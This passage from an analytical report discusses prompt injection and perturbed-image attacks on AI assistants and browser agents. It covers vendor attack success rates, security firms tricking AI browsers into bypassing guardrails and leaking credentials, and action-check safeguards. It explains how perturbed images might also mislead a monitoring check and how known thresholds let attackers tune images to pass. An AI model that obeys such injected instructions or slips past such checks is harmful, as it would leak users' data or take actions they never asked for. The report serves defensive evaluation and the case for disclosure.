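Anthropic chose to publish these figures and has an interest in the comparison. However, the set-up didn't obviously favor its models, since they ran without their safeguards against prompt injection, while the others may have had some. The attacks were again injected instructions, so the ranking may not hold for perturbed images. Claude models did best here, but M-Attack-V2 changed Claude Sonnet 5.5's descriptions more often than those of any of the three GPT-6 models.

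Security firms have also got past the defenses of finished products. Mascellino (2026), in *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*, reports that the firm LayerX tricked several AI browsers, including OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas and Perplexity's Comet, into bypassing their guardrails. PromptArmor, an AI security company that benefits from such findings, reports successful attacks on every major vendor's models in its benchmark of office tasks, *FrontierBreach*. It calls the benchmark the only known one to succeed against Gemini 4 Carbon. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

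The best outside evidence on how deployed assistants handle perturbed images is still the transfer attacks on commercial models. In those tests, attackers often changed how models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI described an image, despite any defense the vendors had in place. The results don't show whether the vendors used a weak defense or none. A failed attack doesn't establish that there was a defense either, because images optimized on other models often fail against undefended models too.

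Tests on the models alone also don't show how a finished product would respond. For example, the probes in Claude in Chrome might flag an image that fools the same Claude model elsewhere. To find out, researchers would have to test perturbed images on the whole product with its safeguards on.

### Checks after the model

Vendors rely heavily on measures that limit what a misled assistant can do. By default, Claude in Chrome approves actions it judges safe and blocks or pauses the rest, though users can choose to approve every action themselves. It asks for confirmation before certain risky steps, such as downloading a file or entering sensitive information, and for permission before opening a financial site. Anthropic blocks some categories of site, and a company's administrator can restrict the extension to an approved list. Microsoft's measures, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back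 as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, include hardened system prompts and FIDES, which tracks how far data can be trusted and restricts an agent's actions accordingly. These measures should work well when a perturbed image makes an agent email private data, because that action doesn't match the user's request. They should help much less when the image makes an agent choose the wrong backpack, which is why WebGuard didn't stop WebMirage. The action check in Claude in Chrome also has access to the latest screenshot, which helps it judge the action in context but means that a perturbed photo might mislead the check as well as the agent. Limiting the agent to trusted sites avoids this problem, though not on a marketplace where strangers upload the photos.

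### Whether vendors should publish more

Operators need to know some of what a vendor does to images to choose their own defenses. If a vendor already purifies images, a second purifier would remove more detail for little benefit. If the vendor shrinks images, an operator's detector should examine the reduced version, so the operator needs to know its dimensions. Outside researchers also need to know about a defense to run an adaptive attack on it.

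VentureBeat reports that Anthropic broke down attack success rates for Claude Opus 4.6 by task, number of attempts and safeguards. In a coding environment, one attack never succeeded in 200 attempts. On tasks using a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the attacker had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. A buyer who saw only the coding result would badly underestimate the risk for an agent that works from screenshots.

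Publishing the settings also makes errors easier to correct. The Opus 5 card reported a success rate of 0.39% for computer use without extended reasoning or probes. Gray Swan later found that the model had used extended reasoning in those runs, and the corrected rate was 3.57%. System cards also let outsiders compare vendors' reporting. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares the transparency and verifiability of cards from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

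The main argument against disclosure is that it helps attackers. An attacker who knows that a vendor compresses images can optimize an image to survive the compression, as in the PRAC tests. One who knows a detector's threshold, or receives its exact score for every image, can keep adjusting an image until it passes. Vendors may also worry that buyers will misread a published rate. The Decoder's headline about Opus 5 suggests a solution to browser-based prompt injection, although the article explains that the 0% rate requires auto mode.

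These are good reasons to keep thresholds, model weights and random seeds private, but not to withhold test results. A vendor could publish the following without giving attackers much help:

1. Which kinds of altered image its scanner is meant to catch: those with readable text, those whose text appears only after shrinking, and those with perturbations but no text.
2. The size at which the model receives images.
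3. Attack success rates for perturbed images at several budgets, with and without safeguards, including white-box attacks that take the safeguards into account.
4. The scanner's false positive rate on ordinary images, and the clean accuracy loss from any transformation.

The second item would help someone prepare an image-scaling attack, but so would showing users the reduced image, which Trail of Bits recommends as a protection. The third matters most for closed models, because outsiders can't run white-box tests on them. Anthropic's prompt injection results omit the fourth in both cards, so an operator can't tell how often auto mode interrupts harmless work. Vendors that prefer not to publish their settings could share them in confidence with an outside tester, who could attack the real defense and report only the results.
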